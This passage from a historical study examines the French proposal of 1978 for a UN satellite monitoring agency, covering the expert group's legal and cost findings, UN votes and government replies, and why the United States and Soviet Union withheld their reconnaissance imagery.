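George Ignatieff, who represented Canada on the Security Council during the Six-Day War of 1967, thought that even limited coverage would have been a great improvement. According to Dorn, he told a workshop in Toronto in 1986 that the agency would have spared the council "the ridiculous position of having to read the New York Times" while both superpowers had current information on the fighting. But Ignatieff was a committed supporter of the proposal, and his complaint was about information the superpowers had and did not share. In 1967, an agency at its first stage would have learned no more than the council unless Washington or Moscow had sent it pictures.

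In its memorandum, France named only the Security Council as a body that could request a crisis investigation without the consent of the state concerned. Ushioda argues that the General Assembly could also investigate, under Articles 10 and 11 of the UN Charter and its own established practice. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so a protector of state B could not have blocked the request alone. B's neighbours and allies might still have refused to tolerate this, and Ushioda expected governments to resist crisis monitoring more strongly than treaty monitoring.

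### Whether the agency would have been legal

The experts concluded that no provision of general international law, including space law, prevented an intergovernmental organisation from monitoring by satellite. American officials had been much less sure of this in the early 1960s.

Ushioda sets out the legal grounds for the agency. The UN Charter commits members to take "effective collective measures" against threats to peace, and the agency's purpose fitted that aim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves states free to explore and use space. Its Article VI expressly covers activities by international organisations and makes both the organisation and its member states responsible for complying with the treaty. Later conventions on rescuing astronauts, damage from space objects and registering satellites also provide for such organisations. States had accepted the practice of photographing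 other countries from orbit by the end of the 1960s.

In 1979 the experts left open the harder legal question of who could see the results. They agreed that the handling of sensitive and non-sensitive data needed careful study, and noted that governments might change their minds about what was sensitive once many of them had satellites.

Governments settled part of the outer space committee's dispute over distribution in 1986, when the General Assembly approved principles on remote sensing that give a photographed country access to the data on non-discriminatory terms and at reasonable cost. The principles cover only natural resources, land use and the environment. Cuba had asked in 1985 whether they should also ban remote sensing for military purposes, but the idea found too little support. Ushioda argues that the principles would not have hindered the agency, because they either do not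 cover military observation or cover it without forbidding it. But they gave the agency no rule for distributing military images, and in 1992 she still ranked control of the data among the agency's hardest problems.

France wanted the monitoring agency to be a specialised agency of the UN. The experts thought this unsuitable, because specialised agencies report to the Economic and Social Council, and monitoring weapons goes beyond that council's field. A body under the Security Council would have been exposed to the veto. One under the General Assembly would probably have rested on a resolution alone, and the experts thought a task so close to states' security should rest on a treaty. Ushioda infers that they preferred the model of the IAEA, which has its own founding treaty and reports to the General Assembly.

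Like the French plan, the experts' version needed a new treaty, which states could choose not to join. But governments could not later blame a legal prohibition for their failure to create the agency.

### What it would have cost

Dorn's 1987 review gives the experts' cost estimates in 1980 prices. The experts did not know what the final system would look like, so they offered approximate figures for several versions.

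| Stage | Cost of setting up | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Centre to process and interpret images | $8 million | $25-30 million, plus any images bought |
| 2. Ten receiving stations | $60-80 million | About $2 million, apparently per station |
| 3. Three satellites | About $1 billion ($300-400 million each) | No separate figure |
| 3. One manoeuvrable close-look satellite, with research and all technical facilities | $1.5 billion over ten years | No separate figure |

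Nearly all the cost was in the last stage, which would have made the agency independent. The centre and all ten stations would have cost $68 to $88 million to set up, less than a third of the price of one satellite. The experts noted that the agency could save a good deal at any stage by using other nations' facilities, if they allowed it, but would then depend on them.

The experts concluded that even the most complete version would cost "well under 1 per cent" of the world's annual spending on armaments. The close-look satellite would have cost $1.5 billion over ten years, or $150 million a year. Colleen Sullivan, an American supporter of the agency whom Dorn quotes, put world military spending between the special sessions of 1978 and 1982 at over $1.6 trillion, or about $400 billion a year. The satellite would have cost about 0.04 per cent of that.

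The experts were right by a wide margin, but their test was easy to pass. One per cent of world arms spending was $4 billion a year, so a programme more than twenty-five times as expensive as the close-look satellite would still have cost less.

The United States had made a very different comparison on 12 April 1979, two months before the experts first met, when it told Waldheim that the agency's overall cost would be "quite considerable, possibly equal to the entire present United Nations budget". It was counting the purchase and launch of satellites, data processing and a highly expert staff. The British Foreign Office included a version of this claim in a publication of February 1980, and Lord Kennet, a member of the House of Lords, asked whose estimate it was. The foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, answered in Hansard (1980), the official record of the British parliament, that the passage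 summarised estimates that others had given. He cited the American reply as an example and admitted that Britain had neither made its own estimate nor consulted any contractor.

Carrington also gave the figures needed to check the claim. The UN's 1979 budget was about £224 million, or roughly $490 million at about $2.20 to the pound. France had estimated in 1979 that the agency would need £667 million to £696 million (about $1.5 billion) over five to ten years, plus about £90 million ($200 million) a year in operating costs. The experts later gave the same $1.5 billion figure for the close-look satellite.

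| Version of the agency | Cost per year | Share of the 1979 UN budget | Share of world arms spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: one close-look satellite over ten years | $150 million | 31% | 0.04% |
| France: initial outlay over ten years, plus running costs | About $350 million | 70% | 0.09% |
| France: initial outlay over five years, plus running costs | About $500 million | 100% | 0.12% |
| Four close-look satellites, each at the full $1.5 billion | $600 million | 122% | 0.15% |

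The American claim was about three times too high by the experts' figure for a single satellite. By France's estimate, it was almost exactly right for an agency built in five years and close for one built in ten. These sums are probably too high, because the full running costs would not have begun until the equipment existed, and four satellites, the number Dorn's 1986 article gives for the most comprehensive version, would not have needed four separate research programmes.

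The wording of the American claim is ambiguous. The more natural reading compares the agency's annual cost with the UN's annual budget, which makes the claim a fair estimate at the upper end. If the claim instead compared the agency's total cost with one year's UN budget, it understated the cost by about two-thirds, since $1.5 billion was about three years' worth. A government that wanted to show how expensive the agency was is unlikely to have done that.

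Both sides were therefore describing roughly the same amount of money. Five hundred million dollars a year was as much as the UN spent on its regular work and about an eighth of one per cent of world arms spending. Governments could not tell from either comparison whether the agency was worth their share of the cost. If the United States had paid a quarter, as it did of the UN's regular budget, its share would have been between $38 million and $150 million a year. Sweden or India would have paid far less, for pictures it could not get elsewhere.

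Cost deterred some governments. Ron Cleminson, a Canadian foreign ministry official, told the 1986 workshop that the agency did not exist partly because of the price of launching satellites and running ground stations. He also cited the sensitive question of who would receive the data and the superpowers' refusal to cooperate. Cost explains the absence of the third stage better than that of the first, an image centre that would have cost $33 to $38 million in its first year, about 7 per cent of the UN budget. Governments could have opened the centre and stopped there, though they may have hesitated to start something whose later stages they could not afford. Funding alone, however, would not have been enough to obtain images for the centre.

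### What the experts could not find out

The experts had no access to that imagery or to the people who controlled it. No official from either superpower sat in the group, so the members relied on public sources to describe what military satellites could do. In the preliminary report they qualified their statements with phrases such as "according to certain sources". The lack of access probably did little harm to the technical findings, because the experts needed to know that half-metre pictures were possible but did not need the exact limit of the best American camera.

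The absence of American and Soviet members mattered far more for the first stage, when the agency would borrow its data. In 1979 the experts called the gradual approach "technically feasible" and saw it as a way to limit the cost. They also noted that borrowing data "would require arrangements between the agency and the suppliers of data". None of them could say whether the suppliers would agree, or on what terms. An American or Soviet member could at least have listed his government's conditions, or said that it would not agree on any terms.

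The unanimous vote of 1979 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of the experts came from countries that had no reconnaissance satellites and stood to gain from the agency, and they were led by a French official whose employer was building an observation satellite. Agreement among these thirteen countries shows that the idea made sense to the states that would have used the agency, but not whether it made sense to the states that would have had to supply it.

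Eleven years later, Ushioda repeated the experts' assumption that members would cooperate, writing that the agency could expect to receive data from their military satellites. Yet the experts' own findings gave satellite owners little reason to join.

The experts had access to some evidence of whether governments would support the French proposal. On 27 August 1979, two weeks before their second session, Waldheim circulated member governments' written views on it, including the American reply. But the experts kept to their instructions, which covered technology, law and money.

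## Votes and written replies: what governments said in public

The experts had left open whether the satellite owners would cooperate. Governments could address that question in three UN General Assembly votes and in letters that the Secretary-General published in 1979. The votes and letters show the positions governments were willing to take in public. Evidence of their private reasons has to come from archives and officials' later testimony.

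### Three votes and a silence

The Assembly first voted on 14 December 1978, when it adopted a resolution asking for governments' views and for the expert study. The vote was 121 to none, with 18 abstentions. According to the roll call in the United Nations' *84th Plenary Meeting* (1978), the Soviet Union abstained along with most of its allies and several states friendly to it, including Cuba and Mongolia. The United States was the only Western country to abstain. All fourteen of its NATO allies voted in favour, as did China and one member of the Warsaw Pact, Romania.

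Dorn reports that when the Assembly's First Committee debated the proposal that autumn, the American ambassador called it premature, costly, ill-suited and controversial. The United States still abstained, so the absence of votes against the resolution does not mean that no government opposed the agency.

A year later, after receiving the experts' preliminary conclusions, the Assembly asked them for a full study. Again nobody voted against, and abstentions fell to 11, with both superpowers still among them. France and 26 other states had sponsored the 1978 resolution, and about 35 governments sponsored the 1979 draft, which the United Nations circulated in November. None of the 1979 sponsors belonged to the Warsaw Pact, and France was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers among them. The sponsors wanted the Assembly to take a decision at its 1982 special session.

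The experts reported ten months before that session opened, but by Dorn's account the delegates held no formal discussion of the agency. Some governments that had supported the idea were now looking for something smaller. The Netherlands, which had welcomed the French plan in 1979, still called it "praiseworthy" but expected "serious political and practical problems, including financial ones" in the short term. It also doubted that every country would accept such intrusive collection of information. Japan suggested that the UN begin with a small division in its disarmament centre to gather information on compliance and keep lists of experts. The Canadian delegation did not mention the agency, although Canada had sponsored the 1979 resolution and a parliamentary committee had urged the government to give discussions of the agency "affirmative support". Italy still wanted the agency, as a source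 of information for a broader verification body with its own inspectors.

In August 1982 governments met again at a UN conference on outer space. Dorn writes that the superpowers "apparently" blocked attempts to discuss the agency there, but he gives no source.

France then took the proposal back to the Assembly's regular session, which adopted a new resolution on 9 December 1982 by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to report on practical arrangements for carrying out the experts' conclusions on institutions, and it put the agency on the agenda for 1983. Dorn reports that the Soviet Union and its associates, which had abstained twice, now voted against. The United States abstained for the third time, and so did Cuba.

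The Soviet switch may reflect a change in the resolution more than a change in Soviet policy. In 1978 and 1979 the Assembly asked for studies, which a government could allow without accepting their conclusions, but in 1982 it asked how to set the agency up. Yet the United States, which had rejected the agency in writing, only abstained on the same resolution. The switch may also reflect the sharp decline in relations between the superpowers after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The voting figures do not show how much each change mattered.

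In his report of 5 October 1983, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar noted that the Assembly "would have to decide upon a process and a legal framework" that could lead to the agency. This meant that the UN Secretariat could not create it and states would have to found it by agreement. In 1979, Spain had suggested a diplomatic conference to draft a convention, but the Assembly did not take up the idea. Dorn, writing in 1987, found that the Assembly had not formally considered the proposed agency since 1983.

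### The 38 replies of 1979

The written replies show governments' positions more fully than the votes do, but fewer governments sent them. Waldheim received 38 replies, from about a quarter of the UN's members. Thirty-six came from governments that had voted for the study, so 85 of the 121 in the majority did not reply. Neither did the Soviet Union or any of the Warsaw Pact states that had abstained with it.

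| Position in the 1979 reply | Governments |
|---|---|
| Support (13) | Argentina, Bolivia, Dominican Republic, France, India, Iraq, Italy, Kenya, Mauritius, Pakistan, Sweden, Turkey, Uruguay |
| Support with conditions, or pending the study (22) | Austria, Belgium, Canada, Central African Empire, Denmark, Egypt, Finland, Greece, Japan, Kuwait, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Peru, Portugal, Qatar, Romania, Spain, United Kingdom, West Germany, Yugoslavia |
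| Opposition (2) | Cuba, United States |
| No opinion given (1) | Venezuela |

Classifying the letters takes some judgement. Dorn counts 21 governments as supporters without reservations, but these include Kuwait, Mexico and Qatar, which all reserved their final view until the experts had reported, and Venezuela, which wrote only that a group of experts had started work on 1 May 1979. Britain is the hardest to classify. It did not say that it wanted the agency. It asked who would build, operate and pay for the satellites, and wanted the UN to avoid anything that might "prejudice the effective verification of existing arms control agreements".

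Support was sometimes thin even among the 13. Iraq and Mauritius each replied in a single sentence, and Turkey said it would not take part in any technical work for the time being.

Nine governments wanted the countries that owned satellites or the relevant technology to be involved in some way: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, Greece, Japan, Peru, Spain and West Germany. Japan thought it "essential to get the concurrence" of states that could launch satellites. Canada doubted that the most advanced of them would reveal the full extent of their expertise. In March 1979, more than two months before the experts first met, Belgium proposed starting with an inquiry, mainly among the states with the technology, into how best to carry out the plan. The UN began instead with a group that had no American or Soviet member. The agency's supporters therefore knew from the start that the plan depended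 on the United States and the Soviet Union, and several of them said so.

Spain drew the most radical conclusion. It considered an agency that relied on borrowed images "far from perfect" and thought only complete autonomy would make it fully effective. The agency would therefore need its own satellites and rockets, and all or part of a launch site, so that it could send up a satellite in an emergency before fighting broke out. But Spain could list only American, Soviet and European rockets as candidates, and the European one, Ariane, had not yet flown. Until it did, the agency would have needed a superpower to launch its satellites.

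The supporters also disagreed about who should see the results. Romania wanted the agency to communicate its findings to all states and the general public. Yugoslavia wanted equal access for all members, but also wanted the agency's activities to be acceptable to the countries under observation. Spain and West Germany asked for safeguards against misuse of the data. Romania also went further than anyone on funding. It proposed that savings from disarmament pay for the agency and that, in the first stage, the most heavily armed countries provide satellites free of charge, though neither country with such satellites had offered any.

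### The American objections and the answers to them

The United States replied that the agency would be "neither feasible nor desirable in the foreseeable future". In its letter, it cited the cost and six other difficulties. Waldheim published all the letters together, so no government answered the US objections point by point, but several letters contain at least part of an answer.

The agency's members would have had to decide which places to photograph first, what the images meant and who could see them. The United States expected governments to make these decisions themselves rather than leave them to the agency's staff. If governments decided by consensus, the agency would soon be paralysed. If they voted, some would be outvoted on matters of vital national security, which neither large nor small states would accept.

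France responded by taking the most sensitive decision out of the agency. Under the consent rule, which France restated in its 1979 letter, the parties to a treaty would "jointly specify" the agency's role, so no majority could have imposed monitoring on an unwilling party. Once the parties had agreed which sites to watch, the staff could have worked through the list, much as IAEA inspectors carry out agreed inspections. But France accepted the risk that the parties would deadlock.

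Its rule also did not cover how to share out the agency's satellites in a crisis, so the American objection stands on this point. If two wars threatened in the same week and the agency had only one satellite, someone would have had to choose between them quickly.

The United States also feared that the agency's members would quarrel over whether a state had broken a treaty. In its view, their conclusions might result from votes or bargaining and would inevitably differ from those of governments with their own sources of information. The public would then lose confidence that anyone could verify arms control, and some governments might avoid new treaties.

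Austria wrote that in a crisis, a power that expected the worst of its adversary might misread its own satellite data and start a war by mistake. It thought an independent system could offer a more objective judgement, and so act as "a sort of international safety net for world peace".

Austria's argument works only in slow crises. If computers wrongly report a missile attack, officers have minutes to find the mistake, and no imaging satellite could help them. An agency might have had time to show that apparent preparations for an invasion were an exercise. Even then, the alarmed government would have had to trust the agency's analysts over its own. The agency would also have needed fresh images from another source, since it could hardly have corrected Washington with pictures that Washington had chosen. Austria's argument therefore depended on the agency having its own satellites, which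 France had left to the last stage.

Friendly governments shared the American worry about quarrels. Britain and Portugal both expected disputes over what the images showed. The French expert's working paper would have left less to dispute by limiting the agency to plain factual reports, but Romania wanted the agency's findings to count as proof before the bodies that judged compliance.

Any UN member could have joined the agency, so many members would not have been parties to a given treaty it monitored. The United States saw obvious problems in letting them all see the data, and thought limits on access would be "difficult to agree on and probably impossible to enforce".

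The letters support the first half of that claim, since the agency's supporters could not agree on the limits. Iraq and Israel had both voted for the study, and neither would have wanted the other to look through an archive of its airfields. The second half is too strong. Egypt suggested that the agency's charter reflect the guarantees in the charter of the IAEA, which handled confidential information about its members' nuclear plants. The joint terms that France emphasized would also have let the parties restrict access to reports to themselves. A leaked report that counted vehicles would have done much less damage than a leaked photograph.

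According to the United States, analysing satellite data takes long experience and may require information from many other sources, which the agency would not have had. The experts broadly agreed with the point about other sources. Egypt gave the best answer, that the agency should supplement conventional methods of verification and combine its work with the IAEA's. An inspector who knows from a photograph where to look can learn what the photograph does not show. The American point is therefore a reason not to make the agency the only judge of compliance, but it does not rule out using the agency as one contributor among several.

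Monitoring equipment has to suit the weapons it will monitor. The United States pointed out that the agency would be choosing satellites for agreements that did not yet exist, "whose terms cannot be anticipated", and might buy the wrong ones at great expense.

This was the weakest of the six objections. The United States had built its own satellites more than a decade before it signed the treaties that relied on them. A camera that can show a tank or a missile silo is useful whatever the wording of the treaty. France also proposed that the agency add equipment only as its functions grew, and Canada and Austria wanted to establish what there was to monitor before anyone created new machinery.

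Starting the agency without its own satellites would have avoided that risk, but the United States objected to this too, because the agency would depend on data that individual states selected for it. The Americans also wrote that it was unrealistic to expect states to hand over raw data if its release could expose what their satellites could do and "facilitate evasion of agreements".

A state that has promised to destroy its bombers but wants to keep a few could use satellite pictures to learn how good a dummy has to be to pass for a wrecked aircraft, or how much camouflage will hide a real one. It could also learn from them which of its bases someone is watching. The Soviet Union could track American satellites and so knew roughly when they passed overhead, but it could not be sure how much their cameras showed.

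The letters contain little that answers this. Austria argued that sharing would benefit the satellite powers by reducing other countries' distrust of them. That gives them a reason to share but does not reduce the risk. France was willing to let owners withhold their best images, but any picture sharp enough to show tanks would have revealed much of what the owner wanted to hide.

Of the six objections, this one did the most damage to the plan as France had designed it. The agency could have worked with imperfect voting rules and with analysts who needed outside help, but without images it would have had nothing to vote on or analyse. If the United States believed the danger of evasion was serious, it could withhold its photographs without persuading anyone else.

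The American letter ended with the general principle that the parties to an agreement could verify it most effectively themselves. This described the 1972 agreements well, since both parties had satellites. The Netherlands pointed to treaties whose verification depends on satellites that most of the parties cannot launch. Those parties cannot do the verification themselves, so an agency, it said, "could obviously fill a need". The United States did not discuss such treaties, although it had helped to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had many parties without satellites.

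### Control without disarmament

Cuba, the only other government to oppose the agency in writing, argued much as the United States had. It wanted the parties to each disarmament measure to choose a means of monitoring suited to that measure. A general agency, it wrote, could delay more effective measures and "would impede the proper implementation of disarmament agreements". It added that monitoring must not interfere in a country's internal affairs. Dorn traces this concern to the end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when Cuba refused to let the Red Cross oversee the dismantling of Soviet missile bases there, although Washington and Moscow had agreed to it.

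Dorn suggests that the Cuban letter probably also represented the Soviet view in 1979. That is plausible, but the only evidence is the letter's resemblance to later Soviet statements, and Cuba did not join the Soviet Union in voting against the agency in 1982.

The Soviet Union finally gave its reasons when it voted in December 1982. According to Dorn, it said that the agency would establish monitoring and control without any link to disarmament measures, and that the agency's legal nature was still in question. Soviet diplomats had objected to control without disarmament for many years, out of the same fear of spying that had led Khrushchev to reject Open Skies. If both sides were destroying missiles, monitoring would at least serve a purpose that both had accepted.

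France had tried to meet this objection in its 1979 letter. When the agency monitored a treaty, the parties would have defined the link between its work and their agreement, which Moscow said was missing. But the complaint was accurate about the agency's other task, investigating crises such as a suspected build-up of tanks on a border, which would have required no disarmament measure. Moscow could have offered to accept treaty monitoring alone, but there is no sign in Dorn's account that it did.

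The legal objection is harder to assess because Moscow did not explain it. Moscow may have meant that satellite monitoring by an international body might be illegal, a view the experts had rejected a year earlier. Or it may have meant that nobody had decided what kind of organisation the agency would be. That was true, but the resolution Moscow voted against was an attempt to decide it.

Within a few years the Soviet position had changed. In 1985 the Soviet Union proposed a World Space Organization, which would have promoted cooperation in space and monitored an agreement to keep weapons out of it. In July 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said the Soviet Union would accept even the most radical forms of control, national or international, including on-site inspection. The United States objected to the proposal and told the UN that it opposed "unnecessary and potentially counterproductive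 new machinery". Dorn saw no sign that the Reagan administration would support the monitoring agency either. By 1986 the Soviet Union had largely dropped its old objection to international control, though Gorbachev had not promised satellite photographs, and the agency still made no progress.

### How much a yes vote was worth

The 1978 resolution on the agency was one of fourteen on disarmament that the Assembly grouped under a single number. It received 121 votes, which was good but unremarkable support compared with the others. The Assembly adopted nine of them that day without a vote, and two more received 129 and 130 votes. A vote for the agency resolution committed a government only to a study, and on the same day Japan had told the Assembly that the agreement of the states with launchers was essential.

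After 1983, the governments that had voted for the 1982 resolution could have held a conference and drafted a founding treaty without American or Soviet permission. They could have started a smaller agency with their own money and planned for their own satellites. The Assembly never called such a conference. The votes don't show whether these governments thought the cost too high or saw no point in an agency without the superpowers, but they do suggest that few of them wanted the agency enough to pay for it on those terms.

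The letters have a different weakness, because diplomats worded them for publication. A government that "welcomes" a proposal "in principle" has promised nothing. In its letter, the United States was unusually frank about its conclusion but careful about its reasons. The most important passage, on raw data, concerns what "States" could realistically be expected to provide. Since the United States was one of the two states concerned, this apparent forecast was close to a refusal. The letter does not explain which capabilities a released photograph would have exposed, or whether older or blurred pictures would have been acceptable.

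## Testimony and archives: why the superpowers kept their imagery

Admiral Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA when France made its proposal, supported the American position against it. In 1985 he wrote that this position had been a mistake and that Washington had wanted "exclusive control over the data we could gather and France and others could not" (quoted in Dorn). The United States had not listed this among its objections in 1979.

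Turner thought the case for exclusive control had weakened because France, India, Japan and a group of West European countries all had satellite programmes operating or in development. He expected American satellites to remain much better, but believed that Washington could share much of its older technology without risk. He proposed an Open Skies Agency to receive and distribute pictures from American reconnaissance satellites. The United States could withhold a picture to protect a particular system, but it would have to hand over certain information regularly, whoever's actions it exposed, or nobody would believe the agency.

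Turner is the best witness on the American side, since he ran the CIA at the time and was admitting an error. But the explanation Dorn quotes is a single sentence he wrote seven years later, while promoting a plan of his own. The government also did not acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office until 1992, according to ASPRS, an American professional society for mapping and remote sensing. Turner could therefore hardly have described a specific danger to its cameras, even if that danger had been the main concern.

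"Exclusive control" may also mean either that Washington wanted to keep an advantage over other countries or that it wanted to decide what outsiders could learn about its cameras. Turner's reasoning fits the first meaning better. A French satellite would at least partly end the American and Soviet advantage, but a coarse French picture would reveal nothing about how sharp American pictures were. The second meaning is still possible, because once France was selling coarse pictures, the United States would have revealed little about its cameras by releasing equally coarse ones.

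Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence when reconnaissance satellites first came into use, also supported international surveillance. In a 1986 article he suggested starting with much better cameras on the civilian Landsat satellites, while American intelligence kept its own information to itself. He expected the system to record dangerous moves by the Soviet Union and its clients before a crisis peaked. Cline evidently thought that shared pictures would embarrass Moscow more than Washington, but his views are not evidence of what officials thought in 1978.

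### A secret that everyone knew

The French government first submitted its proposal on 24 February 1978, to the committee preparing the special session on disarmament. At that time, secrecy rules barred American officials from confirming that the United States took photographs from space, which they called the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance. The rules also covered what the cameras could see.

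*Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives* (Blake, 1978) combines an August 1978 interagency paper with comments by John Blake, the CIA's deputy director for administration. It contains evidence that satellite reconnaissance was already publicly known. President Johnson had told an audience in Tennessee in the mid-1960s that satellites photographed Soviet missile sites. Secretary of State William Rogers had named satellites in 1972 as one of the means of monitoring the first SALT agreements. The CIA had cleared a book in which its former director, William Colby, discussed them. A presidential directive had lowered the classification of the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance to confidential, but officials still could not reveal that the satellites took photographs, and government spokesmen had to say "national technical means".

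Officials kept up the pretence that the satellites did not exist because they thought it protected the other secrets about them. Once the government admitted that the satellites existed, people could use the Freedom of Information Act to ask for details and then for the pictures. Some agencies thought this pressure might be impossible to resist or reverse. Others believed the government could still keep the rest secret, as it did with nuclear weapons, whose existence was public but whose locations were not.

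The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to admit the satellites' existence without further study. Carter's administration was negotiating SALT II, a second treaty limiting strategic weapons, and opponents claimed that the United States could not tell whether Moscow was cheating. Blake wanted a two-month study first. He called an admission without pictures "an empty shell" that would convince no doubters, and he worried that pictures would help the Soviet Union hide things better. The government might also have to describe in court what the satellites could do in order to prosecute a man named Kampiles for allegedly selling sensitive material.

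In a speech at Cape Canaveral on 1 October 1978, Carter acknowledged that the United States used photoreconnaissance satellites. According to *Unsolicited Proposal to Assess*, a paper in the CIA's released files, the admission was part of the preparation for the expected Senate fight over SALT II. The pictures remained classified.

For the first seven months after France submitted its proposal, the United States could not officially have offered to lend the agency photographs, because it did not admit to taking any. That limited what American delegates could say at the special session, but it does not explain why Washington went on opposing the agency after Carter acknowledged the satellites in his speech and American officials could discuss them in general terms.

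Special security restrictions also kept much satellite imagery from US military commanders until President Nixon relaxed the controls in the 1970s, according to ASPRS. A government that had only recently given its own commanders wider access was unlikely to share the imagery with an agency that any UN member could join.

### Papers from inside the government

American officials argued about openness throughout the 1960s and most of the 1970s. Some believed that telling the public, allies or even Moscow more about the satellites would help American policy, according to the National Security Archive (2007), a research centre in Washington that collects declassified records. The archival evidence on the French proposal is thin. Two declassified papers deal directly with giving satellite pictures to an international body or with the French plan, and neither records a decision by Carter or his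 cabinet. The contents list of the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI* has 31 documents on the special session, and any such decision would most likely be among them.

The older of the two papers, *A Proposed "Open Skies" Policy* (Teller, 1976), concerns a decision from 1966. In it, Teller told President Ford's intelligence advisers that Johnson had appointed a committee to consider a joint plan with the Soviet Union to publish satellite photographs and give them to the United Nations. Its members included Richard Helms of the CIA and Cyrus Vance, who was secretary of state when France made its proposal. The committee advised against the plan and, according to Teller, considered the political reasons sufficient on their own. It suggested keeping the idea in reserve for a disarmament proposal that would need openly acknowledged satellites.

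Teller, the physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, listed the committee's main arguments against publication. It might provoke a confrontation with Moscow. The Soviet Union was then behind in strategic weapons and might try to hide this with boasts that would speed up the arms race. If satellites seemed good enough, other countries might stop supporting American demands for inspections on the ground. Governments might suspect that their enemies were receiving pictures of their territory, and people everywhere might resent the loss of privacy.

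Teller thought most of these arguments had expired by 1976, since the Soviet Union had caught up and the SALT agreements protected satellites. He wanted to make all American satellite photographs public property, available on request a week or more after a satellite took them. He admitted he might not be impartial, and he was summarising a ten-year-old report, but his account is the clearest evidence that senior officials had rejected UN access to satellite photographs for reasons unrelated to protecting cameras. President Nixon turned down a similar suggestion in a brief statement in 1972, but Teller did not give the statement's reasons.

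The other paper is the CIA's *International Political Implications of Public Release of Selected Satellite Imagery or Information* (1979), a secret memorandum that an interagency working group finished on 5 January, three weeks after the Assembly's first vote on the agency. The group's task was to predict how foreign governments would react if Washington published some of its pictures. The group gave the French plan less than two of the memorandum's 23 pages and assumed that the United States would oppose it.

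It also assumed that no American would sit among the UN experts, who did not meet until June, so Washington had apparently decided to stay out of the study before it began. The working group even saw an advantage in staying out. If the United States published pictures, the French might hope that it was dropping its opposition, and its absence from the experts' meetings would discourage that hope.

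The officials warned that publication of the pictures would undermine the American case by suggesting that Washington had not been "as concerned as we had professed to be" about protecting its intelligence capabilities. They were predicting what other governments would conclude, not admitting that the concern was false. The remark shows that Washington was using the argument about sources and methods against the French plan.

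The working group also argued, as the public letter later did, that photographs were hard to interpret and that this would cause quarrels. Its members were writing in a secret paper, so they probably believed these objections and had not invented them for the UN. They mentioned the superpowers' monopoly only as something other countries might come to resent. This is weak evidence against Turner, since a government would not normally record a wish to keep that monopoly in a working-level paper on a different subject.

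### Secrecy and the veto in Moscow

The evidence on Moscow is poorer still. It consists of Soviet proposals and speeches, and of what American officials inferred from them.

For decades the Soviet Union had tried to prevent any international inspectorate from acting against its will. In 1946 the United States proposed an atomic authority whose findings of violation no state could veto, and Moscow rejected the proposal. The Soviet plan of 1947, which Dorn describes, would have put inspectors under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and apparently would have let them start work only after nuclear disarmament. Moscow did accept inspection "without veto" in a joint statement of principles with Washington in 1961. But the statement concerned general and complete disarmament, in which states would give up their armies, and neither government carried it out.

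France's plan posed little threat to the veto, which would still have applied to any request from the Security Council. The veto therefore explains Moscow's general distrust of international control better than it explains a vote against this agency.

Secrecy is a better explanation than the Soviet Union's treaty limits on sharing satellite images. In May 1978, the month of Giscard's speech, the Soviet Union and seven allies signed a convention under which a state could freely distribute satellite images only if their resolution was coarser than 50 metres. Anything sharper needed the consent of the country in the picture. The agency would have needed images at least ten times sharper, so the rule would have covered nearly all its work. But the French plan also relied on consent, so Moscow could have followed the rule and still lent the agency pictures of any country that agreed.

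The Soviet Union had still not formally acknowledged its reconnaissance satellites, and the American working group thought it "very unlikely" to join any shared release of sharp pictures. Soviet officials would also have feared that comparison with American images would make their own technology look inferior.

The group thought Moscow would be most alarmed if released pictures could help China, particularly those of Soviet bases near the Chinese border. China had voted for the study of the agency and could have joined it. Under the French expert's working paper, members would have agreed to an archive of images of their own territory, so if the Soviet Union had joined, Chinese officials might have been able to ask for pictures of those bases.

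Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union accepted checks far more intrusive than satellite photography. Dorn reports that in 1986 it let American scientists install earthquake detectors near its nuclear test site and promised to let inspectors watch the destruction of chemical weapons. At a conference in Stockholm that September, it agreed to inspections and to foreign observers at large military exercises, though it insisted that no state need accept more than three inspections a year. In 1988 it made its own proposal for an international verification agency. Soviet secrecy can therefore help explain the 1982 vote, but it does not explain well why there was still no satellite monitoring agency from about 1986 onwards, when the main resistance was American.

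### Five explanations

These sources support five explanations for the superpowers' refusal to share their imagery, all of which could be partly true. The superpowers may have wanted to protect "sources and methods", meaning how their intelligence services collected information. They may also have valued their monopoly on the imagery, feared that the agency would rule against them, preferred to deal with each other directly, or doubted that the agency would be competent.

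A government's response to two hypothetical compromises could help show which of these motives it had. In the first, the owners would give the agency only old or coarse pictures. In the second, they would give it none, and the agency would fly satellites that other states had paid for.

| Motive | Lending only old or coarse pictures | Letting the agency fly its own satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting sources and methods | Probably acceptable | Acceptable |
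| Keeping a monopoly | Acceptable if the pictures had little value | Unwelcome |
| Fear of adverse verdicts | Unwelcome | Worse, because the owner could not select the evidence |
| Preference for direct dealing | Acceptable outside superpower treaties | Acceptable outside superpower treaties |
| Doubts about competence | Harmless but of little use | A waste of money |

In its 1979 letter, the United States offered no pictures, old or new, and it also objected to the agency having its own satellites. Protecting sources and methods cannot explain the second objection, because a camera built in Europe and run by the UN would not have revealed how American cameras worked.

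Doubts about competence were sincere, but they cannot have been decisive. The CIA memorandum noted in passing that sharp pictures are easier to read than coarse ones and that many people with minimal skills could work on them. It also noted that the United States was partly funding regional centres, including ones in Nairobi and Ouagadougou, that helped developing countries interpret civilian satellite images. Washington could have supported similar training for the agency's analysts. The centres did not deal with weapons, which are harder to identify than crops, but US support for them shows that the government did not regard foreign inexperience as permanent.

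Doubts about the agency's usefulness also extended beyond the two governments that owned the satellites. Freedman and Schear (1986), in *International verification arrangements*, asked what effect the agency would have on security and arms control. They noted that many countries felt they could contribute to verification as the technology spread, and proposed several other ways for them to do so. An official who did not want to hide anything might likewise have looked for wider participation outside a single satellite agency.

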